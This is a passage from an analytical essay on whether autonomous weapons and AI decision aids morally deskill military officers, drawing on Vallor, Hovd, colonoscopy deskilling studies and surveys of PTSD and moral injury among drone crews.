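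Vallor's point about automation applies to more than weapons. Researchers at West Point, the US military academy, developed an algorithm that ranks the members of a terrorist network as targets and tends to rank mid-level lieutenants above commanders. Suppose officers came to rely on such software to choose the target, decide whether to kill or capture him, and pick the time and the weapon. Soldiers might still carry out the raid, but Vallor asks what moral skill their officers would need beyond passing on the software's decisions accurately.

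She presents this as a risk and says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question. Computers, for example, relieved many office workers of filing and copying and left them with more demanding work. She also accepts that an army could deskill its officers without any machines, by making them follow legalistic templates and decision trees. *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor 2015) gives more attention to the possibility that technology could improve moral skill, although she thinks market and cultural forces are not driving it in that direction.

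### The comparison with craft skills

The word "deskilling" comes from the sociologist Harry Braverman, who described how factory owners used automated tools to replace skilled machinists in the twentieth century. The machinists lost pay and bargaining power, but Vallor is more interested in the loss of the skill itself. Many people regret the decline of handicrafts even though factories make perfectly good cups and chairs, because they value the human ability to make such things, however good machines become at it. Vallor thinks moral skill is valuable in the same way, and far more so.

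This is why she says "there is a price to pay here even if civilians do not suffer". Vallor (2014), in *Armed Robots and Military Virtue*, likewise holds that armed robots may damage soldiers and civilians ethically whether or not they reduce casualties. If she is right, the claim about skill holds even if the weapon that struck the workshop never does worse than the officer.

The comparison with pottery is imperfect because killing, unlike pottery, is something nobody should want more of. Before anaesthesia, a good surgeon could amputate a leg in a couple of minutes. Surgeons have mostly lost that skill, and hardly anyone regrets it. Judging well whom to kill might likewise be a skill that is admirable while people need it and no loss afterwards. Vallor could reply that anaesthesia removed the need for speed, but autonomous weapons do not end the killing. She describes a future in which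 humans start wars and suffer from them but no longer make considered choices about who dies. As long as a country kills people, it seems reasonable to want some of its citizens to understand what would justify a killing. That reply supports preserving the skill somewhere in the country, but it does not show that every officer at a console must have it.

### The supervisor problem

Vallor's most practical argument is that people who supervise automated systems may not develop the judgement they need to do it well. She imagines software that defends a government's computer network and can counterattack intruders, but only if a person approves each counterattack. To be fit to overrule the software, that person needs to be good at judging whether a counterattack is proportionate and aimed at the right party. On most theories of expertise, people become good at such judgements by making them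 many times, learning from their mistakes and taking correction from someone more expert. The supervisor can't get this practice because the software now makes the decisions.

The problem gets worse with each generation of officers. The first officer to supervise the workshop weapon might have approved hundreds of strikes herself, but her replacement will have spent a career watching a machine approve them. He may also suffer from automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement. Vallor adds that one person may have to supervise dozens or hundreds of machines with very little time for each, which would leave less discretion than an air traffic controller has.

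Her premise about expertise is probably too strong. A passenger who has never driven can tell that a taxi is going the wrong way down a motorway, and an unpractised supervisor could stop a weapon that was about to attack a school bus. He would struggle with closer cases, such as whether killing one particular fighter is worth the risk to the family next door, and in those cases it is also hardest to know that the machine is wrong. So a human on the loop is still of some use as a guard against gross errors, but the supervisor problem is a serious objection to relying on him for fine moral judgement.

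An army could avoid moral deskilling by having officers keep making some of the decisions themselves, which is partly why Vallor wants to limit where armies use automation. This policy has a drawback if the machine makes better decisions than the officers, because they would be practising on real people.

### Snap judgements, simulators and programmers

Vallor considers three objections. One is that soldiers under fire rarely deliberate, so automation takes little moral reasoning away from them. She replies that a virtuous person is someone who can see the right course quickly, without working through principles. Stopping an armed operation from descending into chaos takes a great deal of moral knowledge. Not every officer has it, but if nobody in the chain of command does, good rules of engagement will not help, because nobody will be able to apply them.

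In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. He trusted them and authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants people to make such decisions in close combat, although he thinks software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome. He had elite troops, air support and several sources that agreed, and he still got it wrong, so leaving the decision to a person does not guarantee that it will be right. But he also learned of his mistake within moments from a panicked radio call, which is the kind of feedback from which Vallor thinks people learn, and he immediately told his commander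 that the decision had been his.

Another objection is that soldiers could practise in simulators. Vallor doubts that a simulation would have enough detail or moral gravity to produce real virtue. Her doubt about gravity is more convincing than her doubt about detail. The officer in the workshop case already sees her targets on a screen, and a trainer could show her a recorded feed that looked the same. She would know that nobody was going to die, which might make her careless, but she could still learn to look for signs of a family next door.

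A little evidence suggests that structured practice helps people who oversee machines. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes three pilot studies in which participants worked through the ethics of an AI scenario together. The researchers judged that the exercises improved moral reasoning and increased engagement. However, these were feasibility studies, and they did not follow anyone into a job where a wrong decision would hurt somebody.

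Finally, Vallor asks how the engineers who program the weapons could acquire the moral skill to exercise it in place of soldiers. Reading about just war theory does not make anyone good at applying it, and an engineer in an office has even less practice than the supervisor. Armies could bring experienced officers into the design team, but that would work only until the last of them had retired.

### Whether soldiers learn morality from war

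In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) agrees that new technology could deskill soldiers morally but thinks Vallor is wrong about how. On his reading, her argument works only if military virtue is a separate kind of virtue that people can learn only in war. If military courage is just courage exercised in war, then a reasonably decent recruit already knows a lot about right and wrong. He has to learn to apply that knowledge to a new situation, and he can do that with new tools.

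Hovd rejects the idea of a separate military virtue for two reasons. The idea would undermine civilian control of the armed forces, because members of the US Congress who had never fought would be as unfit to judge the army as Vallor's supervisor is to judge the weapon. It is also psychologically implausible, since the average soldier sees too little combat to form a habit from it.

Hovd then takes up an example that Vallor herself uses. In March 1968 American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people around the Vietnamese village of My Lai. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot supporting the operation, realised what was happening and landed between the advancing troops and the fleeing civilians. Hovd looks for the source of this courage in Thompson's life before the army. Thompson had been a boy scout and was active in the Episcopal Church, and his family denounced racism in Georgia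 when he was a child. Hovd sees no reason why a person with that upbringing could not supervise autonomous weapons well.

The example counts against Vallor more than Hovd says. The men who did the killing were fighting the same war as Thompson, so the war itself cannot explain why he acted differently. But Vallor does not need to claim that soldiers learn everything from war. A kind person who becomes a children's nurse still has to learn on the ward how to tell a frightened child from one in pain. Likewise, the officer's upbringing taught her that it is wrong to kill a family for little reason, but not how to tell from a video feed that a family is there. Hovd accepts that soldiers need this situational awareness, so his disagreement with Vallor is about how much moral skill a person can bring from ordinary life. His point about Congress is weaker, because legislators judge laws, budgets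 and whole campaigns, usually over months.

### Deskilling an institution

Hovd argues instead that moral skill depends on the institution in which a soldier works. He compares it to skill in American college basketball, which banned dunking from 1967 to 1976, allegedly because one tall player, Lew Alcindor, dominated the game. A player who relied on dunking had the same body and training the day after the ban, but was worse at the game. Similarly, new technology can change what a military role demands while the person in it stays the same.

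Hovd thinks this happened with drones. They made air strikes cheaper and removed the risk to pilots, so the United States carried out many more of them. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that nothing about the technology itself was unlawful and that the country had used air strikes against enemy leaders since the Second World War. Hovd objects that this defence covers only individual strikes and leaves out what it was like for civilians to live for years with armed aircraft overhead. An operator could judge every strike on his own screen sensibly without seeing that the whole campaign had become disproportionate. Autonomous weapons would allow a much larger increase in scale, because an army could add more of them without adding people to supervise each one.

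Hovd concludes that moral deskilling is more likely among military leaders than among operators. If that is right, keeping the officer in the loop is a poor remedy, since she sees only one man and one van and can't know from that how many other vans there are. The skill claim also becomes one about the army rather than individual soldiers. Hovd does not mind if soldiers lose moral know-how, as long as the army as a whole keeps it in its procedures or even in the design of its machines. He cares whether the institution works well, while Vallor also thinks it is bad in itself for people to lose the skill.

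In *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* (Journal of Military Ethics, 2023), Guha and Galliott doubt that deskilling is the right concept, though they think the question behind it is critically important. Hovd's account of Braverman suggests one reason for the doubt. Braverman described a power struggle in which employers broke a craft into small tasks so they could control the work and replace the workers. Generals who buy autonomous weapons are not usually trying to control their soldiers' consciences. Guha and Galliott also complain that the debate confuses the soldier with the warrior. The distinction could matter because it is easier to see how someone at a console could show a soldier's discipline and restraint than a warrior's courage. Finally, they object that the concern depends on a highly speculative picture of autonomous weapons.

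### Güneysu's defence

Güneysu answers some of these critics. The theologian Nigel Biggar has suggested that soldiers who work with AI will be "differently skilled" rather than deskilled. Güneysu replies that someone whose new job demands less judgement has become less skilled, whatever else they have learned. He responds to the charge that deskilling is speculative by pointing to civilian work such as nursing, where studies have described it after major changes in technology. He says it would be natural for armies to follow the same pattern.

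He also connects deskilling to Kelman's point about authority. Soldiers who see a weapon succeed repeatedly may come to treat its output as they would orders from a seasoned veteran. They would then see no point in asking whether it was morally right, and so would get no practice in moral judgement. Since the army would train new recruits for a job that requires less judgement, each generation would start from a lower standard.

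Güneysu thinks the first signs of moral deskilling have appeared in Gaza, where the Israeli military has used AI systems to generate targets. He cites soldiers who ridiculed the dead, and a case in which soldiers filmed the demolition of a building as a birthday present for a two-year-old girl. These examples are poor evidence for it. A soldier who blows up a building has not handed that decision to a machine, and the soldiers who mocked the dead may not have used the targeting software. Güneysu also mentions other causes, including hostile attitudes towards Palestinians and permissive rules of engagement, and says researchers still have to establish how much of the dehumanisation is due to AI.

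His other case is the American "signature strikes", in which drone crews attacked groups of men because their behaviour matched a pattern, without knowing who they were. A pilot made the final decision and several other people watched the video, yet some strikes hit weddings. Güneysu takes this as a warning about machines without pilots. It is also a case of people with plenty of practice judging badly.

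### Looking for a direct test

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of moral deskilling, in soldiers or anyone else. Such a study would measure how well people judge moral cases on their own, have some of them hand such decisions to a machine for several months while the others kept making them, and then retest both groups without the machine. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) collected 937 papers, 584 of them empirical, for *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*. Only 21 of the empirical papers were about recent AI, and most of those relied on self-reports. The work they found on moral deskilling was mainly conceptual.

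The closest military study is *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025). In it, 62 American cadets spent three months of a course working with an adviser on simulated command tasks. The adviser was a talking robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in a dilemma. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about 4 million.

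After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed it again, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original answer. Robot and human advisers had almost the same influence. These cadets were easily swayed, which should worry anyone who expects a human in the loop to resist a machine. But the cadets faced the dilemma only at the end of the three months, and all of them had an adviser, so the results cannot show whether their own judgement had worsened.

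Landes et al. (2026) distinguish between being convinced by a language model's reasons and simply deferring to it. They suggest that being convinced can help a person grow morally, while deferring can prevent or even reverse that growth. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that reasoned justifications from an AI shift people's moral judgements, partly because people see it as unbiased and "ethically literate". People who defer to machines for years might well lose moral skill, but these experiments measured influence, and neither followed anyone for long enough to find out.

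### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill after working with AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. After that, the centres used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers compared the colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and in the three months after.

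The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained significant when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

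Several details make it hard to know what caused the fall. After Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, so they did 1,382 procedures in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier one. The patients may have been different, and the doctors busier. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, which often happens by chance when a high figure returns to its average. Most of the fall occurred among the five female doctors, whose rate went from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the change among the 14 male doctors was small enough to be due to chance. Doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per patient as before.

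The detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3 per cent, also lower than the doctors' rate without it a few months earlier. Either the AI made up for only part of a loss of skill, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

A later trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

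| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The less experienced doctors look better in the last column, but that difference almost disappears once the analysis allows for which doctor did each procedure. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the final stage. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, although doctors may have improved over those years for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning,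 found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That would explain how doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience could get worse within three months, which seems too fast for them to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma.

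A lapse of attention differs from the problem Vallor describes and is in some ways easier to fix, because an army could restore attention by taking the machine away for a while. It is still a problem for human supervision, since a person on the loop never gets that break. Neither study tests people who never learned to do the job without the machine, which is the hardest part of the supervisor problem. Even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

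### Spotting a polyp and noticing a bystander

Finding an adenoma is a perceptual skill, and a moral skill may decay more quickly, more slowly or not at all. But much of what Vallor means by moral skill is also noticing things, and an officer who has stopped scanning the video for signs of a family is much like a doctor who has stopped scanning the bowel wall.

People learn the two skills differently, however. A doctor can find out whether she was right from laboratory tests on the tissue she removes. An officer who approves a strike often never learns who was in the house, and no test can show her whether a fighter's death was worth the risk to his neighbours. If skill needs corrective feedback, as Vallor says, such officers may acquire less skill than their experience suggests, and would then have less of it to lose when machines decide.

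People also practise moral skills outside work. An endoscopist does not look for polyps at home, but an officer has to be fair to her colleagues and patient with her children. If Hovd is right that military virtue is ordinary virtue in a particular setting, some of this practice should carry over. Finally, people who do wrong often know what they ought to do. A doctor who sees an adenoma will nearly always remove it, whereas a soldier can see that a prisoner is helpless and hit him anyway. The endoscopy studies are therefore a fair guide to whether an officer would keep noticing the neighbours, but they provide little evidence about whether she would still care about them.

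### How much skill there is to lose

Vallor's argument assumes that soldiers develop moral skill by making their own decisions about force. Some relevant evidence comes from Iraq, where in 2006 a US Army mental health survey of soldiers and Marines asked about ethics for the first time. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that commanders in Iraq had requested the ethics questions to improve training.

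According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. One in ten said they had mistreated noncombatants or damaged property unnecessarily. About a third said they had insulted noncombatants, according to the Sun Journal.

These figures measure attitudes and admitted conduct rather than skill, and some of those who did not agree with the statement may have had no firm view. They also describe troops on the ground, many of whom had lost friends, and an officer at a console might answer differently. Still, these troops had a great deal of practice in the actual conditions of war, and if that practice builds moral skill, it had not built much respect for civilians.

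A later study gives more reason to doubt that skill comes from practice. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, The Lancet, 2011) assessed a programme in which officers of an infantry brigade in Iraq led their soldiers in discussions of film clips. Afterwards, 97 per cent of participants said the training had made it clear how to respond to noncombatants, and soldiers reported less misconduct than before. The strongest predictor of unethical behaviour was how often and how intensely a soldier had been in combat. PTSD did not predict such behaviour once the researchers accounted for combat.

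Soldiers may have become less willing to admit to misconduct after their own officers had lectured them about it, so the training may have worked less well than the reports suggest. The finding about combat is harder to reconcile with a simple version of Vallor's argument, since the soldiers with the most experience of fighting behaved worst. She could answer that she means guided practice, in which a beginner learns honesty from someone who is already honest and is corrected along the way. A frightened soldier in a firefight who has just lost a friend has neither the guide nor the correction. She could also point out that the discussions took place seven to eight months into the deployment, when the soldiers had plenty of experience to discuss, so the success of the discussions does not show that a classroom could replace experience.

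Armies can neglect this kind of teaching even without machines. Clark, a Marine Corps major, wrote in a thesis that the Corps' instruction in combat ethics had become stagnant before 2006, and that the Corps renewed it after the survey and a series of questionable incidents in combat. When the Army released the survey results, it stressed that under good leaders people who have a bad thought do not act on it. This fits Hovd's view that much depends on the institution. It also suggests that the officer who approved the workshop strike would learn more from reviewing the footage with a senior colleague than from approving another hundred strikes alone.

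## Surveys and interviews with drone crews

Thousands of people have done a job much like that of the invented officer at the console. Two people fly a Predator or a Reaper, both large armed drones, often from a base thousands of miles away. According to Campo (2015), a US Air Force officer who has flown both, the pilot moves the aircraft into position and releases the weapon, while the sensor operator keeps the camera on the target and, if necessary, guides the missile with a laser. Someone else authorises the strike, but the crew can still hold their fire, so they are humans in the loop.

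In war, people who can clearly see those they kill are usually in danger themselves. Drone crews are not, so fear for their own lives cannot explain any distress they feel after a strike. Yet they see the people they kill more clearly than most airmen have. Peter Lee, in *The Distance Paradox*, notes that a First World War pilot might shoot down an aircraft from 100 yards, while Second World War bomber crews flew at up to 25,000 feet and could not make out anyone below. The Reaper's camera gives its crew a view equivalent to being roughly 100 yards away. Sixta Rinehart (2026), in *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*, puts the apparent distance as close as ten feet, and adds that crews fly back over the site after a strike to check the result.

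Some critics expected killing by drone to feel like playing a video game, because working through a screen would affect crews more than seeing their targets would. If they were right, an army could keep a human in the loop and still lose the sense of gravity about killing that Heyns and Scharre want to preserve.

### Why a lawful killing can still injure the killer

Christian Enemark takes the opposite view in *Drones Risk and Moral Injury*. An army usually judges a strike by whether the target was a combatant and whether the expected harm to civilians was out of proportion to the military gain. The person who carried out a strike can accept that it passed both tests and still believe that he did something a good person would not do. Most people grow up believing that killing is wrong, and military training suppresses that belief for a while but does not remove it. Telling such a person that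 the strike was legal may not help, because he never doubted it.

Enemark gives three reasons why drone crews might be especially likely to judge themselves in this way:

- Soldiers have traditionally felt entitled to kill people who could kill them. A drone crew runs no such risk, and without it a strike can feel more like slaughter than war.
- A soldier abroad spends months in a place where killing is part of the job. A drone crew goes home after each shift to people among whom killing is forbidden.
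- The camera shows the target drinking tea, shopping or doing laundry, which makes it hard to think of him only as an enemy.

His main example is Brandon Bryant, a former US sensor operator. Bryant's crew followed five men carrying explosives through Afghanistan, waited until the men were asleep, and killed them. Bryant later called it "cowardly murder". When an interviewer asked whether he had PTSD, he said his problem was more moral injury.

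Enemark expects strikes like this one to weigh more heavily on crews than strikes in defence of troops under attack. The crew has usually watched the target for longer, and the target is not about to hurt anyone. But Enemark relies on a handful of public testimonies, and says he means to highlight the risk of moral injury, not to measure it.

If he is right, people can feel the burden of killing through a screen, and defenders of human deciders need this to be true. The burden would also depend on who is at the console, because someone who sees nothing wrong in killing an enemy fighter would not injure his conscience by doing it, however many he kills.

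### PTSD among drone crews

Most of the survey evidence comes from the US Air Force's School of Aerospace Medicine. Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, invited crews from 17 squadrons to fill in an anonymous online questionnaire, and an estimated 49 per cent, or 1,094 people, responded. They rated 17 PTSD symptoms from 1 to 5 on a standard checklist, so the lowest possible total was 17. The average was 23, and only 17 people reached 50, the score that the researchers treated as a sign of high risk. A similar survey in 2010 had found a higher rate. The Air Force had since given crews better access to psychologists and, in some units, more predictable shifts, which the researchers think may have helped. However, the survey had also moved from paper to online, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

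Another paper from the same group reports a rate of 4.3 per cent among 1,084 operators. In their 2017 review, *Eye in the sky*, Wallace and Costello explain that this figure includes people with moderate scores, between 37 and 49. They think this was reasonable because people with milder symptoms sometimes develop the full disorder later. The two samples are so close in size that they may overlap. If they do, much of the difference between 1.57 and 4.3 per cent comes from the researchers' choice of cutoff scores.

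Both figures are far below the 10 to 18 per cent that researchers have found among military personnel returning from deployment, but above the rate of under 1 per cent in the medical records of Air Force drone pilots. According to a study of those records from 2003 to 2011, doctors had diagnosed PTSD in three of the pilots.

The gap between surveys and records probably reflects what people are willing to tell a doctor. Wallace and Costello cite evidence that military personnel are two to four times as likely to report symptoms anonymously as in a screening that identifies them. Aircrew have an added reason not to report symptoms. In the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, the former Reaper sensor operator Tanner Yackley explains that operators who take a common type of antidepressant cannot fly.

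A much larger study, *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022), used medical records to follow 678,548 enlisted soldiers between 2012 and 2014, of whom 2,856 had served as drone operators. After adjustment for age, sex, time since combat and other differences, drone operators were 34 per cent less likely to be diagnosed with PTSD. Doctors were also 35 per cent less likely to screen them for it. Among soldiers who were screened, drone operators scored about the same as the others after similar adjustments. The Army may choose more resilient people for the job, or operators may hide their symptoms to keep it. Nelson and colleagues also think it plausible that repeated exposure through a screen dulls the emotional impact, as the video-game critics feared.

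| People studied | How researchers identified PTSD | Rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 Air Force drone crew, 2010 | Anonymous checklist, score of 50 or more | 5% | 2% of noncombatant airmen |
| 1,094 Air Force drone crew, surveyed again | Same checklist and cutoff | 1.57% | None |
| 1,084 Air Force drone crew | Same checklist, including moderate scores | 4.3% | 10–18% of personnel returning from deployment |
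| Air Force intelligence operators | Anonymous online survey | 2.5% | 2% of other staff in the same units |
| 2,856 Army drone operators | Diagnosis in medical records | 3.26% | 6.87% of other enlisted soldiers |

The intelligence operators are a useful comparison because they watch similar live video in support of combat but do not fire weapons. If firing added much to the effect of watching, drone crews should have clearly higher rates of PTSD than the intelligence operators, and they do not. The comparison is rough because the rates come from separate surveys. The surveys of drone crews also combined people who had killed with people who had not, and most Army drones carry no missiles.

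These studies are good evidence that flying armed drones does not usually cause PTSD, but they are a poor guide to the burden of killing. The definition of PTSD that Chappelle and colleagues used requires a person to have felt intense fear, helplessness or horror during the event. A sensor operator who guided a missile calmly and later concluded that he did wrong may have felt none of these. He could lose sleep over it for years and still score well below 50.

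### Killing and exhaustion

When Chappelle and colleagues asked crews to name their main sources of stress, they named understaffing, long hours, rotating shifts and extra paperwork. Nobody listed combat among the worst. People who worked more than 50 hours a week were about four times as likely to have a high PTSD score, but only 17 people had such scores, so the true figure could be anywhere from just over one to eleven times.

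The question was about occupational stress, so the answers don't show that crews mind the shifts and not the killing. Someone troubled by a single strike might still name the shifts as the worst thing about the job. Long hours also mean more time watching the video, which the researchers suggest could be why the people who worked longest had more symptoms.

A later study makes it harder to attribute all of the crews' symptoms to fatigue. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019), in *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, surveyed 715 crew members who had witnessed at least one traumatic event as it happened. Of these, 6.15 per cent met the criteria for PTSD, a higher rate than in the earlier surveys, as expected in a group selected for exposure. The odds were higher for those who worked more than 50 hours a week and for those who had witnessed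 more events in which bystanders died.

In the workshop case, this suggests that the deaths of the two neighbours would trouble the officer more than the death of the man with the van. This fits Williams's idea of agent-regret, since nobody meant to kill the neighbours. However, crews also watch bystanders die in other people's attacks, so the result may partly reflect what crews saw and could not stop.

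### Measuring moral injury directly

In 2017, Wallace and Costello searched for research on moral injury in drone operators and found none. The first studies were small. In one, ten British Reaper operators described experiences that the researchers classed as moral injury. They linked it to distressing images, poor psychological training and intense scrutiny at work. Interviews with ten volunteers can show that moral injury occurs in drone operators, but not how common it is.

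In a larger study published in August 2026, *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues surveyed about 370 active-duty personnel who work with remotely piloted aircraft. They asked participants how often they had seen 16 kinds of combat event on screen, which the study calls vicarious combat exposure, and how well colleagues and leaders supported them. A nine-item questionnaire measured three forms of moral injury: witnessing wrongdoing, doing wrong oneself, and betrayal.

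Vicarious combat exposure was related to moral injury about twice as strongly as support was. Events that involved non-combatants, or that left people feeling responsible, mattered most. Support from leaders was mainly associated with a weaker sense of betrayal. The researchers also tested whether support reduces the effect of exposure. Only about 10 to 15% of these tests gave significant results, compared with the 5% expected by chance, and some of the effects ran in unexpected directions.

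The finding about responsibility is the best survey evidence so far that drone crews feel something like the burden Heyns describes. However, both kinds of event were most strongly related to the witnessing form of moral injury. If killing were the main cause, one would expect the strongest relationship to be with having done wrong oneself. Crews may be troubled largely by what they watch other people do. Yackley similarly says that in his ten years in the job, the aftermath of a missile strike was hard to see, but what people on the ground did to each other stayed with him more.

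Even this questionnaire does not quite measure moral injury. Respondents report whether they believe they have seen, done or suffered something that violated their values, and they can answer yes without any lasting harm. Colon Rivera and colleagues add that people with the most injurious experiences may be more likely to leave the job, which would keep them out of surveys of serving personnel.

Congress has since called for a broader study in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026. The act directs the Secretary of Defense to assess how far drone operators and the intelligence staff who support them suffer from PTSD, moral injury, depression, burnout and anxiety. Treating moral injury separately from PTSD improves on most earlier surveys. Asking each person whether they had killed anyone would also help, because researchers could then compare those who had with colleagues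 who had only watched.

### What crews describe

For his thesis, Joseph Campo interviewed 111 members of Predator and Reaper crews in 13 American squadrons, all of whom had killed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Playing Around*, about 74 per cent reported an emotional reaction to their first strike. More than a fifth of the crew members had felt both positive and negative emotions about the same event. None thought flying a drone was like playing a video game.

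Campo's results support only part of Enemark's account. Strikes in which bystanders died or nearly died produced some of the strongest reactions, as Enemark would expect. So did strikes made when friendly troops were in danger, which Enemark thought would be easier to live with. This second result may not contradict him, because Campo also counted positive reactions, and crews who save soldiers' lives are often proud of it.

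Campo found that crews who had tracked a target for a long time before killing him reacted much like crews who had not, and that high-definition video made no difference either. Enemark's third reason predicts the opposite, and many of the stories that crews tell also suggest it. In The Intercept (2021), an analyst who had watched a man being "a normal dad" every day for six months describes finding the strike emotionally difficult. Such cases are memorable, and interviewers naturally ask about them. Campo's finding suggests that they are not typical, although he may have had too few long-tracking cases to detect a modest effect.

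The circumstances around the strike seem to have mattered more. Crew members in squadrons that did not usually socialise after a mission were more than three times as likely to report a negative emotional response to their first strike. Those who had felt unprepared to kill, or who had no earlier combat experience, also reacted worse. Former fighter and bomber pilots had fewer negative reactions than pilots who had flown transport or reconnaissance aircraft. The finding about socialising is a difficulty for the view that the burden is a response to the moral facts of a killing, since socialising afterwards does not change those facts. However, company may help people bear what they feel, and the squadrons may have differed in other ways.

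Lee interviewed 45 serving and 21 former members of the Royal Air Force's two Reaper squadrons, along with 24 spouses and partners, and sat behind crews as they worked. He told The Psychologist that on his second day with one squadron he watched two strikes, which killed one person and then six. During the first strike Lee ever observed, the sensor operator held his breath for the half-minute the missile was in the air, then said his heart was beating out of his chest. Lee (2019) quotes someone who had killed from both conventional aircraft and a Reaper and was surprised that his body reacted the same way to each, with a dry mouth, tension and a sick feeling in the stomach.

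A racing heart alone doesn't show a moral response, since a surgeon or a footballer taking a penalty may have one too. But some of Lee's interviewees did describe moral responses. Jamie, a mission intelligence coordinator, had served on the ground in Afghanistan and joined the Reaper force to protect troops. In his first strike, his crew followed every procedure and destroyed a Taliban vehicle loaded with explosives, but they also killed several civilians. They then watched for hours as people removed the bodies. "You never want to forget," he told Lee, and he wanted to carry on with the job. His reaction is close to what Williams thought a decent person would feel after doing harm without fault.

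Others felt much less. One experienced crew member said he was "absolutely cold" during a strike and that his heart rate barely changed. Ken, who no longer flies the Reaper, misses the thrill of planning an attack, and his wife agreed that the work had hardly affected him. Lee found only a few people at either extreme. Most said the work affected them but was bearable, and they complained more about being tired.

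These accounts have limits. Campo was a lieutenant colonel who had commanded a squadron, and junior airmen may not have told him everything. Both researchers mostly interviewed people who had stayed in the job. Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers (2024), in *A Playstation Mentality to Killing?*, interviewed 11 people from the United States, the Netherlands and Israel who knew how drone pilots work, including scholars and a therapist. They thought that drone pilots suffer mental health problems, and that the military is more likely to stigmatise them because they are so far from the fighting. If so, some crew members will have played down what they felt.

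The crews in all this research also flew large drones, usually from safe bases. Pilots of small first-person drones in Ukraine often work close to the front, where the enemy hunts them, so their distress would be harder to separate from fear.

### Low distress and numbness

If most crew members really do feel little distress, defenders of human deciders could read this in two ways. The crews may have understood what they did, judged it justified and accepted it, in which case they have carried the burden well. Or they may have stopped noticing that they are killing people. Sixta Rinehart reports that the philosopher Adam Henschke counts this numbing as a second type of moral injury, in addition to the familiar distress. Both groups would get the same low score on a questionnaire about symptoms.

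The difference matters a great deal to the argument because an officer at peace with a justified strike still has the moral agency that Heyns wants to protect, while a numb one has lost part of it by doing the job that was supposed to preserve it. Jake, a sensor operator Lee met, had noticed the change in himself. He hated having killed people "in a very calculating manner", and also hated that he now seemed able to live with it. He was not numb, because his adaptation still troubled him, but someone who had adapted completely would have no such distress to report.

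### Whether the burden changed how crews acted

The claim that feeling the burden of killing makes people hold back needs evidence about conduct, but there is very little, and most of it comes from Campo's interviews. About 4 per cent of his interviewees (four or five people) had at some point opted out of a strike to avoid killing, and half of those had tried to hide this from their leaders. This suggests that crews can refuse but do not feel free to do so openly, which weakens the case for relying on their reluctance as a safeguard.

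Campo also found 22 cases in which a crew had permission to fire and chose not to, as C4ISRNET (2015) reports. The crews thought the situation did not call for a strike or that it would do too much collateral damage. Their restraint may have saved lives, and it is the best evidence from drone crews for keeping a person in the loop. But it does not show that they held back because of the burden of earlier killings. A crew that had never killed anyone might also have held fire, and so might a well-designed machine with a strict limit on civilian harm. There is also no count of the strikes that crews should have declined but carried out.

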